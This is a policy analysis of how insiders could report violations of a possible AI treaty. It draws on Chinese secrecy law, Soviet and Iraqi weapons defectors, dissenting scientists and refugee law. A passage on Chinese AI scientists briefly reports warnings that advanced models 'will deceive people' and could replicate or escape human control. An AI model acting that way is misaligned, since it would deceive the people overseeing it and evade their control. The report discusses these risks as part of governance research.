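A whistleblower protection clause in the treaty would probably not be enough by itself. China's constitution does not settle whether treaties override ordinary laws. Some statutes, such as the Civil Procedure Law, give treaties priority within their own field, but the State Secrets Law does not. Article 9 of the Criminal Law, reproduced in Warnath Group's *China Criminal Code* (2015), applies that law to crimes specified in treaties China has joined. Prosecutors could use it against people who build a forbidden AI system, but it does not give whistleblowers immunity.

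The Foreign Relations Law of 2023 further weakens the engineer's position. It commits the state to implementing its treaties, but under Article 31 implementation must not harm sovereignty, national security or the public interest. A prosecutor could argue that exposing a secret state project harms all three. To protect the engineer, China's legislature would therefore have to amend its laws, much as Congress would have to amend several American ones.

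China lets IAEA inspectors visit some of its civilian nuclear facilities, in cooperation with Chinese agencies. The State Secrets Law also allows government bodies to give secrets to foreigners under state rules. In both cases the state decides what to reveal. A whistleblower exemption would give individual employees part of that decision.

To protect the engineer in Sichuan, the exemption would have to settle at least these points:

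1. **The information.** Evidence of a treaty violation is not a state secret, a work secret or "intelligence", whatever its marking, and the secrecy administration cannot rule otherwise after a report.
2. **The recipient.** Reporting to the treaty body is not "illegally" supplying an overseas institution, and answering its questions is not accepting a mission from a spy agency.
3. **Honest mistakes.** The protection covers people who reasonably believed they had seen a violation, even if an investigation finds none.
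4. **Colleagues.** Nobody has a duty to tell state security about a protected report, and officers cannot question staff or search their devices to find out who made it.
5. **Travel.** The person and close relatives can leave China despite the rules on secret posts, exit bans and cooling-off periods.
6. **The armed forces.** The exemption binds the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces and sets its own rules on military secrets.

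The exemption would also have to say who decides whether it applies. If the secrecy administration decided, the accused government would be judging its own case. The treaty body could decide instead, but that would work only if Chinese courts accepted its rulings, and the Party leads both the courts and the secrecy system.

Beijing would be very unlikely to accept all six points, since they would open its military secrets to any employee who suspected a violation. A narrower exemption might be more realistic if it covered a short list of facts, such as a building's location, the number of AI chips inside and the total computing power used in a training run. An engineer could then confirm a number without revealing how the model worked or what it was for, and would know before speaking which facts were safe to disclose. China would still lose the ability to keep a large data centre secret,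 but a state that intended to comply with a limit on computing power would already have agreed to declare most of those facts.

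## Insiders from authoritarian states who revealed weapons programmes

Soviet and Iraqi weapons scientists faced prison or death for disclosing secrets, but a few did so anyway, most of them after leaving the country. The worst delay in disclosure was in the Soviet Union, where a huge biological weapons programme violated a treaty for more than 14 years before anyone from inside it reached the West.

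### 70,000 people and one defector

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons, took effect in March 1975. According to a University of Maryland (2013) presentation on the Soviet programme, American and Soviet negotiators had removed verification from the original British draft. The Soviet Union declared that it had no biological weapons, but it was already building up a new programme that used genetic engineering to make germs resistant to antibiotics and vaccines.

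Ken Alibek, who helped run the programme, estimated that it employed about 70,000 people. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* breaks this down into about 40,000 at Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, about 15,000 at Defence Ministry institutes, about 10,000 working on weapons against crops and livestock, and smaller groups elsewhere. *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek* (Alibek, 1999) gives a lower figure of 32,000 for Biopreparat. Despite this discrepancy, the programme is the closest historical test of Rotblat's argument that somebody will expose a secret programme if it needs enough people.

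Vladimir Pasechnik, the first known defector from the Soviet biological weapons programme, left in October 1989, 14 years and seven months after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. Melman had predicted that a single defector would be enough to reveal a clandestine effort. Pasechnik did reveal the programme, but by then the Soviet Union had developed and stockpiled several weapons.

Far fewer than 70,000 people knew the whole truth. Biopreparat's institutes told outsiders that they did civilian research, which made up about 15 per cent of their work, and told some staff that the secret work was defensive. Only people with an "F clearance" officially knew that the institutes were making weapons. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 staff had this clearance. If the proportion was the same throughout Biopreparat, fewer than 300 people had it. Many others probably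 guessed, since Igor Domaradsky, a senior scientist, remarked that only a child could have failed to see what the work was for.

Staff who guessed correctly might still not have thought they were seeing a violation. *Pravda* announced that the treaty had taken effect but did not print the articles that banned the weapons and required their destruction. Biopreparat scientists later said that nobody had told them about the treaty. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports from interviews with former weapons scientists that the KGB, the Soviet security service, told staff the United States was doing the same work. Bohn's proposal to make governments publicise the law against violations would have addressed this ignorance if Moscow had complied.

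The long delay therefore counts against Rotblat's argument from numbers. It provides little evidence about his proposed legal duty to report, because Soviet citizens had no such duty and the treaty had no inspectorate to receive reports.

Some information got out earlier. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. That November, a Russian magazine reported an explosion and a cloud of bacteria, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. Western governments were suspicious but could not inspect the site, and some of their officials did not take germ weapons seriously. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, recalls that a senior British official called the threat "nebulous" in 1979, despite the outbreak.

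### What Pasechnik and Alibek changed

Pasechnik directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. On a visit to France, he asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. According to FAS, an American scientists' group, he described a programme ten times larger than British and American intelligence had estimated.

The British believed him, but his information took a long time to produce results. Soviet documents that Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, published in translation show how officials responded:

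- In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested giving the Americans some information. The Defence Ministry objected, and the Foreign Ministry backed down.
- On 14 May the British and American ambassadors protested privately. The next day Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry, sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a misleading account of the programme.
- In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons."
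- In January 1991, 15 months after Pasechnik defected, British and American experts made their first visits. They left more suspicious than they had arrived.

The public heard even later. London and Washington wanted to settle the matter quietly, partly to avoid weakening Gorbachev. Pasechnik gave his first interview to The Spectator (1993) and the BBC more than three years after he left.

Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director, fled to the United States with his family in 1992. In *Biohazard*, he writes that he gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of the programme. But the Soviet Union had already collapsed, and Russian president Boris Yeltsin had ordered an end to the work that April. Alibek's case is therefore weaker evidence than Pasechnik's of what people will do under a secure dictatorship.

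In September 1992, after another defector left Pasechnik's old institute, Russia signed a statement admitting the violation and promising access to military sites. Russian negotiators then demanded visits to American military laboratories abroad and lengthy negotiations over definitions, and by 1996 the process had ended. Most of what outsiders know about the programme comes from Biopreparat's former staff. The Defence Ministry's institutes, where officers knew how the armed forces planned to use the weapons, remained closed.

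CISSM (2019), a research centre at the University of Maryland, credits the exposure of the Soviet biological weapons programme essentially to Pasechnik, not to arms control treaties or the Soviet collapse. But the prospect of inspections had some effect before he defected. By November 1986 the Politburo was discussing when to destroy the germ stockpiles, because a planned chemical weapons treaty would bring foreign inspectors into the country. Advanced research continued, probably because it was easier to pass off as defensive.

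### A chemist who stayed in Moscow

Vil Mirzayanov is the only insider in these cases who is known to have made his disclosure in his own country. He had led the counter-intelligence department of the Moscow institute that developed Soviet nerve agents, so he knew the secrets and how the state protected them. The institute dismissed him after he joined the democracy movement. In 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, wrote a newspaper article about a new and highly potent nerve agent. It belonged to a family called Novichok, which Soviet chemists had been developing since the 1970s.

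The Security Ministry, which had replaced the KGB, arrested Mirzayanov on 22 October, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Trial of Scientist Raises Doubts About Russian Freedoms*. Prosecutors accused him of disclosing state secrets but would not tell him which ones, because the details of the charge were also secret. He refused to attend his closed trial in January 1994. Prosecutors dropped the case that March, after American protests, as the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Arms Whistle-Blower Cleared* (1994) reports. A Moscow court awarded him 30 million roubles, about $15,500, in damages, but he lost the award on appeal, according to The Moscow Times' *Court Overturns Award for Mirzayanov*.

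Foreign pressure worked because Yeltsin wanted good relations with Washington. Mirzayanov also had newspapers willing to print his story, which he would not have had ten years earlier.

Nobody in the government denied what he had revealed, but officials disputed whether it was a violation. The Independent noted that the research broke promises by Gorbachev and Yeltsin but no international agreement. Countries did not sign the Chemical Weapons Convention until January 1993. A duty to report treaty violations would therefore not have covered his article, although it contained information the treaty's negotiators needed. Arab News' *The scientist who leaked Russia’s Novichok ‘conspiracy’* recounts his argument that Novichok agents were missing from the treaty's lists of chemicals because Russia had kept them secret. Member states did not add them until 2019, the year after Russian agents used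 one in an attempted assassination in Salisbury, England.

### Saddam Hussein's son-in-law

Iraq, unlike the Soviet Union, had international weapons inspectors on its territory. The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to disarm Iraq after the Gulf War. For four years Iraq hid from UNSCOM that it had made germ weapons. In early 1995 inspectors confronted Iraqi officials with records showing that Iraq had imported more bacterial growth media than its civilian laboratories could use.

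In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's weapons industries, fled to Jordan. He said he had acted in his country's interests, but Middle East Quarterly describes a feud with Saddam's son Uday over money, power and prestige. Iraq soon admitted that it had produced 30,165 litres of germ agents and had possessed 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads to deliver them. It also released a large cache of documents.

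UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) shows that inspectors already knew about documents at Kamel's farm when they interviewed him in Amman on 22 August. Iraqi officials blamed Kamel for hiding the material, an accusation he called a joke. Saddam's government had evidently started disclosing secrets because it expected Kamel to reveal them. A defector can therefore be useful even before inspectors interview him, provided they are ready to follow up.

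In the three-hour interview, Kamel also told the inspectors that "all weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed", although Iraq had kept blueprints, missile moulds and two launchers. After the 2003 invasion, American-led investigators concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed its undeclared germ weapons in 1991, and that Saddam had ordered Kamel to do it.

Few people heard this part of his testimony at the time. According to a *Newsweek* story summarised by Democracy Now!, inspectors kept it quiet to bluff Saddam into disclosing more. When the magazine published the story shortly before the invasion, a CIA spokesman called it "incorrect, bogus, wrong, untrue". Officials had accepted the insider's evidence of Iraqi cheating much more readily than his evidence that the weapons were gone.

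Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996 after Saddam promised to pardon him. Gunmen killed him within days.

### Who discovered Natanz?

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, told reporters in Washington about secret nuclear sites under construction at Natanz and Arak. Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002) reported that the group cited sources inside the Iranian government. Gerami and Goldschmidt (2012) write in *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002–2006* that the announcement set off one of the most intensive inspections in the agency's history. Inspectors found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement.

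The group may have had no such sources for these sites. Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006) argues that American intelligence had already watched the construction by satellite and tracked Iran's purchases. Western officials told a trade journal that the United States had given the IAEA the sites' coordinates about two months before the press conference. The exiles also wrongly described Natanz as a plant for making nuclear fuel. Analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, used commercial satellite images to publicly identify it as a uranium enrichment plant that December.

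Another account, *Report Ties Dubious Iran Nuclear Docs to Israel* (Global Issues, 2009), traces the exiles' information to Israel. It cites a book whose Israeli authors say that intelligence agencies "laundered" information through opposition groups to hide its source. In both accounts, a state probably discovered the sites and the exiles publicised them. The case is therefore poor evidence that Iranian insiders reported a violation, though one may have helped a foreign agency.

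Publicity still mattered because it put pressure on Iran to let inspectors in and on other governments to insist on access. But being right about Natanz did not make the group reliable. When it later claimed that Iran was trying to build a bomb, David Albright, head of the institute that had identified the plant, urged scepticism. He called the exiles "an activist group with a huge incentive" to make such claims, according to Radio Zamaneh's *ISIS rejects claims Iran actively pursuing nuclear weapons*.

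### Curveball

The most damaging false report came from Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer whom intelligence agencies codenamed Curveball. He arrived in Munich at the end of 1999, asked for asylum, and told German intelligence that Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile laboratories. He claimed he was present when an accident killed 12 workers in 1998.

Germany passed his statements to the Defense Intelligence Agency in Washington, which had circulated almost 100 reports from him by September 2001. In October 2002 the United States officially assessed that Iraq had biological weapons, after earlier assessing only that it might. On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim about laboratories, which did not exist, to the UN Security Council. The invasion of Iraq began the following month.

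Janabi had reasons to lie. The CIA later suspected that he wanted permanent asylum, and before the war an officer had noticed that he became less helpful once he had the right to stay. In an interview reprinted by Common Dreams (2011), he gave a political motive: "I had the chance to fabricate something to topple the regime."

The agencies believed him partly because they had badly underestimated Iraq's germ weapons before the Gulf War and did not want to do so again. A presidential commission found that the Defense Intelligence Agency did not try to check his honesty because it saw its role as only passing on information. The Germans would not let the Americans question him. Over lunch in 2002, a German official told a CIA division chief that the source might be a fabricator, but warned that Germany would deny this publicly to avoid embarrassment.

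Analysts did run checks, which seemed to support him:

| What reassured the analysts | Why it proved little |
|---|---|
| His descriptions were detailed and technically sound | A trained engineer could describe a workable laboratory that nobody had built |
| Satellite images confirmed some of the buildings he described | He might have visited them without seeing any weapons work |
| Three other sources mentioned mobile facilities | Each supplied one report; the agencies had already judged one source a fabricator, and another later recanted |
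| American contractors had supposedly replicated the design | Aftergood (2006), in *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs*, reports a researcher's finding that they had produced only drawings |

All of these checks tested whether the story was possible, but he was exposed by checks on whether he had been where he said he was and whether other people remembered the project. Around the end of 2000, German and British officers questioned his former boss, who said his former employee was lying, according to Watching America's *I Lied to Free My Country* (2011). The Germans still took him seriously. In 2001, two foreign services pointed out that images showed a wall across the route he said the trucks used. Analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them.

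After the invasion, investigators interviewed his supervisors, friends and relatives and learned that he had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began. The supposed designers of the laboratories had never heard of him. Travel records showed that he was abroad at the time of the accident he claimed to have witnessed. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. The agency withdrew his reports that May.

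The boss's denial and the images were obtainable before the war, though some of the other evidence was not. A sceptical officer would probably also have exposed the informant by interviewing him. The agencies also needed a rule for what would count as evidence against him, because they treated the failure to find mobile laboratories as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well.

This case gives some support to Rotblat's rule against anonymous reports, because investigators needed Janabi's name to check his travel and employment. But having his name did not help until someone made those checks. A treaty body could keep an informant's identity from governments and still investigate it internally. It would also need to know when two reports came from the same person or exile group, to avoid mistaking repetition for corroboration. A claim about a fixed site, such as a data centre with a known address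 and power supply, would be easier to disprove than one about trucks that could be anywhere.

Even a genuine insider can pass on bad information. The University of Maryland presentation rejects Alibek's claim about an intercontinental missile for delivering germs. He had not mentioned the missile in his debriefings, and American intelligence does not believe it existed.

### Failed channels or missing ones?

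| Source | Where they spoke | Who heard first | Was there an international inspectorate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasechnik | Paris, then Britain | British officials | No |
| Alibek | The United States | American officials | No |
| Mirzayanov | Moscow | Newspaper readers | Not yet; the one for chemical weapons opened in 1997 |
| Kamel | Amman | Probably Jordanian officials; the UN interviewed him within two weeks | Yes, UNSCOM and the IAEA |
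| Whoever revealed Natanz | Unknown | Probably American or Israeli intelligence | Yes, the IAEA |

No treaty body had a channel that Pasechnik or Mirzayanov could have used, so their cases cannot show that such a channel would fail. In Pasechnik's case, a biological weapons inspectorate with a right to visit suspicious sites might have acted on his evidence within weeks instead of 15 months. It might also have investigated the reports from Sverdlovsk ten years before he defected.

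Iraq is a harder test because UN inspectors worked there throughout the four years its germ weapons stayed secret, so Iraqis who knew about them had foreigners to approach. But the inspectors could offer little protection, and Iraqi officials often listened to their interviews with scientists. Rotblat's monitoring offices would have had the same weakness.

Seniority seems to have mattered more than the size of the workforce. Pasechnik directed an institute, Alibek helped to run an organisation of tens of thousands of people, and Kamel headed his country's weapons industries. They knew what the programmes were for, had enough standing for foreign officials to believe them, and could get across a border. A technician at Vector had none of these advantages. Designers of a reporting scheme should therefore focus more on how many people understand a programme and can reach someone outside than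 on how many work on it.

These cases show that closed states can produce useful insider reports, sometimes sooner than democracies do. Israel's nuclear programme ran for about twice as long before Vanunu exposed it as the Soviet violation did before Pasechnik defected, although the Soviet programme employed many times more people who could have revealed it. Successful defectors are easier to count than people who stayed silent or whom the police caught first, so the known cases probably make defection look easier than it was.

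### Surveillance since the 1990s

The KGB had two departments in every Biopreparat institute to control security, records and communications, but they could do little once Pasechnik was in Paris. Modern governments can follow a traveller's phone abroad, search records of who opened a file, and use cameras to identify visitors to an embassy. China's new limits on foreign travel by AI specialists would also block the route Pasechnik used.

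Foreign intelligence services have found it harder to protect insiders who stay in their country than those who leave. American officials told reporters that China had killed or imprisoned more than a dozen CIA informants between 2010 and 2012. Investigators disagreed about whether a traitor had betrayed the informants or China had broken into the system they used to contact the agency. A treaty body would probably have less experience running such a system than the CIA, and would face the same security services.

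Technology has also made reports easier to check. An informant can copy thousands of documents onto a pocket-sized device, and analysts can check coordinates against commercial satellite images within days. Such images would have helped little with Biopreparat, whose laboratories looked civilian from above, but they could help more with a large hidden data centre. The informant might need to send only its location for inspectors to ask to see the building.

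## Scientists who object inside authoritarian states

A scientist who objects to a secret programme can try to stop it from inside instead of telling a foreign government. This is usually safer than defecting, because the information stays with people already cleared to know it. If the objection succeeds, the treaty violation never happens, but the other parties may never learn that anyone planned one.

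### Leverage and its limits

Weapons programmes depend on a few specialists who would be hard to replace. These specialists can object by petitioning the leader, advising against a project in a closed review, refusing an assignment, or working slowly. Leaders can ignore a petition or a critical review without immediate consequence, but refusal and delay deprive them of work they need. Deliberate delay is the hardest of these for historians to document, because anyone who works slowly on purpose has to hide it.

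Authoritarian states sometimes persecute scientists they need. *The Bomb is Back* (Zhao, 2026) recounts how political campaigners attacked China's nuclear weapons complex during the Cultural Revolution. Between 1969 and 1971 they persecuted about 90 per cent of its senior and mid-level scientists and technicians, and many of the most capable died. Valued specialists may also be unable to quit. In 1980 a colleague offered Yu Min, who led China's theoretical work on warheads, a post outside the weapons complex. According to *Red China's "Capitalist Bomb"* (Ray, 2015), Yu stayed because he decided that the leaders would not let him go.

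### Sakharov and nuclear tests

Andrei Sakharov helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb. He argued against nuclear tests from inside the weapons laboratory for several years, long before the government sent him into internal exile in 1980.

Andrei Sakharov's objections to nuclear testing began with an official assignment. In 1957 Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet nuclear programme, asked him for an article attacking an American plan for a "clean" bomb that would leave less fallout. The American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience* describes how he took the task more seriously than propaganda required. He calculated that the radioactive carbon from even a clean one-megaton explosion would kill 6,600 people over 8,000 years. The calculation also applied to Soviet bombs, and he spent the next few years telling his superiors so.

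| Year | What Sakharov wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | At least a year's delay before the Soviet Union resumed testing, while designers developed computer modelling and weapons that needed no tests | Khrushchev refused, and testing resumed that autumn |
| 1961 | No return to testing after a pause of almost three years | Khrushchev rebuked him, and Sakharov helped to build the largest bomb ever exploded |
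| 1962 | Cancellation of one of two tests of nearly identical bombs | Officials secretly brought the second test forward so that he could not interfere |
| 1963 | A ban on tests in the air, in space and under water | Khrushchev signed the partial test ban |

Sakharov was the only person who openly objected at a Kremlin meeting in July 1961. Khrushchev replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov, according to the online exhibition *Responsibility of the Scientist*. Three months later the Soviet Union exploded the 50-megaton bomb that Sakharov's team had designed. By his estimate for clean bombs, the explosion would eventually kill about 330,000 people.

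Accounts differ on how much Sakharov contributed to the 1963 treaty. The American Institute of Physics credits him with persuading the Soviet leadership to accept an American proposal. The Atomic Heritage Foundation says only that his concern influenced officials and contributed to the decision. The second account is more plausible because Khrushchev had other reasons to sign. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and a partial ban let them continue testing underground without admitting the inspectors they had been arguing about. Sakharov succeeded when he supported a proposal that required his government to give up little.

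Sakharov kept his influence by continuing to build the weapons he objected to. After the failure in 1962 he wrote that "you cannot sit on two chairs at once", yet he stayed at the laboratory after the treaty because he thought his presence might be decisive in a future crisis. A scientist who reasons this way has little incentive to report a violation abroad, since he would lose any chance of stopping the next one from inside. Internal dissent may therefore reduce the number of reports that a treaty body receives.

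### Soviet scientists and their foreign colleagues

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Evangelista argues that international networks of scientists and doctors, including Rotblat's Pugwash movement, at times played a crucial role in Soviet policy. They supplied information and ideas to a closed society and encouraged its leaders to choose moderate responses over hard-line ones. Evangelista also argues that centralised power made Soviet leaders difficult to reach, but a scientist who did reach one could change policy without having to win over a legislature. After the Soviet collapse, activists could reach officials more easily, but those officials had less power to act on their advice.

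In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to shoot down missiles from space. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) draws on personal experience to describe the Soviet response. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov had already taken part in official reviews that exposed the weaknesses of similar Soviet proposals. Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Soviet space research institute, then led studies that advised against copying the American plan and recommended cheaper ways to defeat it. The Soviet Union never built a system on that scale. Cost would have been a strong argument against one even without the scientists, but their studies gave the leadership a respectable technical reason not to build it.

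The evidence for Evangelista's thesis comes largely from people with a stake in it. Abrams (2001), reviewing Evangelista's book in *Unarmed Forces*, finds a strong case that such networks helped produce Soviet positions, including Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 testing moratorium, but Abrams had helped found one of the groups that Evangelista studied. Evangelista found less in the Soviet archives than he had hoped, according to notes of an interview in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*.

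The moratorium also shows that a success can end quickly. The United States kept testing, and by December 1986 Soviet officials were proposing to announce that tests would resume, according to the Wilson Center's *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986). The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, about 18 months after the moratorium began.

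That same month Sakharov, newly back from exile, criticized his government's refusal to cut nuclear weapons unless Washington limited SDI at a forum in Moscow. In *Of Arms and Reforms*, he complained that the Soviet press had reported his attendance but not his main points. *Pravda* quoted his criticism of SDI's supporters, which suited the government. Foreign readers of the Soviet press would have seen a famous dissident agreeing with official policy. Two weeks after the forum, Gorbachev dropped the condition for intermediate-range missiles, a step in the direction Sakharov had recommended.

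### The letter from Deng Jiaxian's hospital bed

Scientists with access to leaders do not always recommend restraint. In 1986 Deng Jiaxian, who had led the design of China's first atomic bomb, was dying of cancer. He called Yu Min and another designer, Hu Side, to his bedside to write a report to the Communist Party's Central Committee. In Ray's summary, they argued that the other nuclear powers might soon no longer need explosive tests and might agree to ban them. China had not finished its smaller warheads, so they said it had to test faster while it still could.

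The designers bypassed the bureaucracy and used personal connections to get the report to Deng Xiaoping, China's leader. The Central Committee approved and funded the proposal. China tested a large device in June 1987 and a neutron bomb in September 1988, then carried out a rapid series of tests from 1990 to 1996 to complete warheads for new missiles. In 1996 the government announced that it would conduct one more test before September and then stop. It held that test on 29 July, the tenth anniversary of Deng Jiaxian's death, and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September. In 2021 *Study Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, credited the proposal with bringing Chinese weapons design to the level of laboratory simulation before the ban.

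The three designers wanted China to act before a treaty took effect, and nothing they recommended was illegal. But they used their expertise to minimize how much the ban would restrict their country. Researchers could give similar advice before a limit on AI training took effect, by urging their government to train its largest model first. Once a treaty was in force, the same people would be the best qualified to advise on evading it.

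Some Chinese designers argued for restraint. In 1977 the physicist Huang Zuqia opposed developing a neutron bomb, which kills mainly through radiation, saying it had limited uses and would not work against tanks with special armour. Liu Huaqiu, who worked on the weapon's testing, later argued in print that it contradicted China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The designers still obeyed orders and built it. China tested the bomb but apparently never deployed it, and Zhao reports that Deng Xiaoping and other senior officials thought it would make nuclear war too easy to start. The officials' reasoning resembles the critics', but the critics may not have influenced the decision, since the weapon's main supporter in the army had also lost his position by then. Even Liu thought China should master the technology and keep it in reserve.

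A better-known petition also asked for more technology. On 3 March 1986, four senior scientists wrote to Deng Xiaoping recommending that China keep up with foreign advances in strategic technology. Liu (2019), in *863计划*, reports that Deng replied two days later, calling for a quick decision. The letter led to a national research programme. Chinese publications celebrate petitions that led to national achievements, and a petition that persuaded a leader to abandon a secret weapon would probably remain classified. The published cases therefore do not show how often scientists use petitions to recommend restraint, though they do show that a petition can get a fast response.

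### Two doctors

Physicians in China have made information public after internal warnings failed. In April 2003 the health minister said that Beijing had only 12 cases of SARS, a dangerous new respiratory disease. Jiang Yanyong, a retired army surgeon, knew of about 60 at a single military hospital. He wrote to two Chinese-language broadcasters. Neither used the information, but *Time* magazine then published it. Within days, experts from the World Health Organization visited Beijing's military hospitals. On 20 April the government dismissed the health minister and the city's mayor and raised the official count for Beijing from 37 cases to 339.

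Jiang escaped serious punishment for this disclosure. But in 2004 he used his new standing to ask the leadership to reconsider the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The authorities detained him for about seven weeks and restricted his movements for much of the time until his death in 2023.

After SARS, China built a computer system that let hospitals report unusual infections directly to Beijing. Local officials in Wuhan kept early cases of Covid-19 out of it. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor there, warned former classmates in a private online group about a SARS-like illness, and screenshots of his messages spread. Police made him sign a reprimand for spreading false information. He caught the virus from a patient and died on 7 February 2020. After a public outcry and an investigation by a team from Beijing, the police withdrew the reprimand and apologised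 to his family.

In both cases the spread of the disease soon confirmed that the doctor was right, and the central government could blame lower officials. An engineer who warned about a secret data centre that the national leadership had ordered would have neither advantage. However, Jiang gave a number for a named hospital, and an international body was ready to check it. A treaty could reproduce those conditions. Under rules its members adopted in 2005, WHO can act on unofficial reports, though it must normally ask the government concerned to verify them first.

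### AI scientists in China

Several of China's leading AI scientists warn publicly about the dangers of advanced AI and, unlike Sakharov, have official approval to do so. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, grew out of the concerns of a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Its prominent figures include Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet. Yao warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Another leader of the institute, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction.

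Yao also helped start the International Dialogues on AI Safety, in which Chinese and Western scientists draft joint statements. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the dialogues to the Pugwash meetings. Yao signed the 2024 Beijing statement, which says that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, and a later one from Venice, which calls for research on verifying other states' claims about AI safety. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* reports that the fifth meeting, in 2026, addressed the possible loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems.

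Government policy has moved in a similar direction. China Daily cites an official AI safety framework issued in 2025 and voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies. The scientists may have contributed to this shift, but the government also has its own reasons to control AI companies. The scientists' joint statements concern AI in general and do not oppose any particular Chinese project, so they are good evidence that senior scientists can discuss extreme risks openly but weak evidence that they could stop a secret programme.

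Scientists in authoritarian states might not even know about a secret program they would object to. Zhao finds that the Chinese government excludes many of the country's nuclear policy experts from its deliberations on strategy. In 2019 the head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department told a conference that launching nuclear weapons on warning of an attack would be incompatible with Chinese policy, apparently unaware that China was developing that ability. An AI scientist at an international meeting could similarly give an honest assurance that turned out to be false.

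### Prevention without assurance

Suppose a government has a 30 per cent chance of deciding to start a covert AI programme, and its scientists would persuade it to cancel half the time. The risk that the programme goes ahead is then 15 per cent. A rival that cannot observe the scientists' influence will prepare for 30 per cent, perhaps by starting its own programme. If the rival learned from history how often scientists succeed, it could lower its estimate, but it still could not tell whether this government had listened.

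Weitz's *Chinese Nuclear Testing Allegations* recounts that American officials accuse China of a secret nuclear test equivalent to about five tons of conventional explosive, and that China denies it. Von Hippel and colleagues call the seismic evidence ambiguous. If Chinese weapons designers have since talked their leaders out of further tests, the United States has no obvious way to find out.

Soviet scientists overcame part of this problem by inviting foreigners to take measurements. In May 1986 Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed jointly run seismic stations around both countries' nuclear test sites. Velikhov obtained his government's approval over a weekend, and American seismologists reached Kazakhstan that July. In August the House of Representatives voted to halt all but the smallest American tests as long as the Soviet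 Union did the same, although the Senate took another six years to agree. Velikhov later took American visitors to a laser site that the Pentagon had described as part of a secret Soviet version of SDI, where they found only low-powered lasers.

These visits worked because Gorbachev wanted foreigners to see his restraint. They revealed nothing about subjects he preferred to hide, such as the Soviet germ weapons programme, which continued throughout. Joint measurements would therefore help a government prove that it had accepted its scientists' advice, but would not expose a government that had rejected it.

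A treaty could reveal more disagreement by requiring each party's scientific advisers to send their opinions on compliance, including minority opinions, directly to the treaty body. Regular meetings between named scientists would also help, because foreign colleagues would notice if an outspoken participant stopped coming. China's new limits on travel by AI specialists make such an absence harder to interpret, so some meetings would need to take place in China.

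Senior scientists could also sign a yearly statement that they knew of no violation. Refusing to sign would be less dangerous than making an accusation, and would give the treaty body a reason to look more closely. As with interviews, a government could choose signatories who knew nothing, so the treaty body would also need to ask them in private what work they had been allowed to see.

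## Asylum, rewards and protection for people who report treaty violations

Foreign governments can offer informants who get out of a closed state a place to live, legal status and money, and several AI proposals rely on such offers. The offers are most useful to people who are already abroad or can leave with their families. They do little for an engineer who has to stay, because foreign governments cannot stop the state from punishing an informant at home.

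### Getting out

An informant must first contact someone without attracting attention. The compulsory visits that Baker and colleagues propose would hide an informant among hundreds of coworkers. If a verifier instead asked to see a few people by name, security officers would know whom to question afterwards.

Leaving the country is harder, especially for the AI specialists whose travel China now restricts. A treaty could require regular technical meetings abroad, so that a trip alone would not look suspicious. But the government would still choose who went, and it could keep their families in the country.

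Protecting relatives may be the hardest problem. An engineer who escapes with a spouse and children may leave behind both sets of parents, siblings, nieces and nephews, any of whom could lose a job or be arrested. A treaty body could ask to meet these relatives regularly and treat their disappearance as a violation, but it could not bring them out of the country without the government's consent.

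### When an informant is a refugee

The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people outside their own country who have a well-founded fear of persecution because of their race, religion, nationality, social group or political opinion. An informant would normally rely on political opinion. In *Klinko* (2000), Canada's Federal Court of Appeal held that a Ukrainian businessman had expressed a political opinion by complaining about corrupt officials, although the Ukrainian state did not officially condone the corruption. The same year, in *Grava v. INS*, an American appeals court accepted that exposing corrupt officials could be political, but said that not all whistleblowing is.

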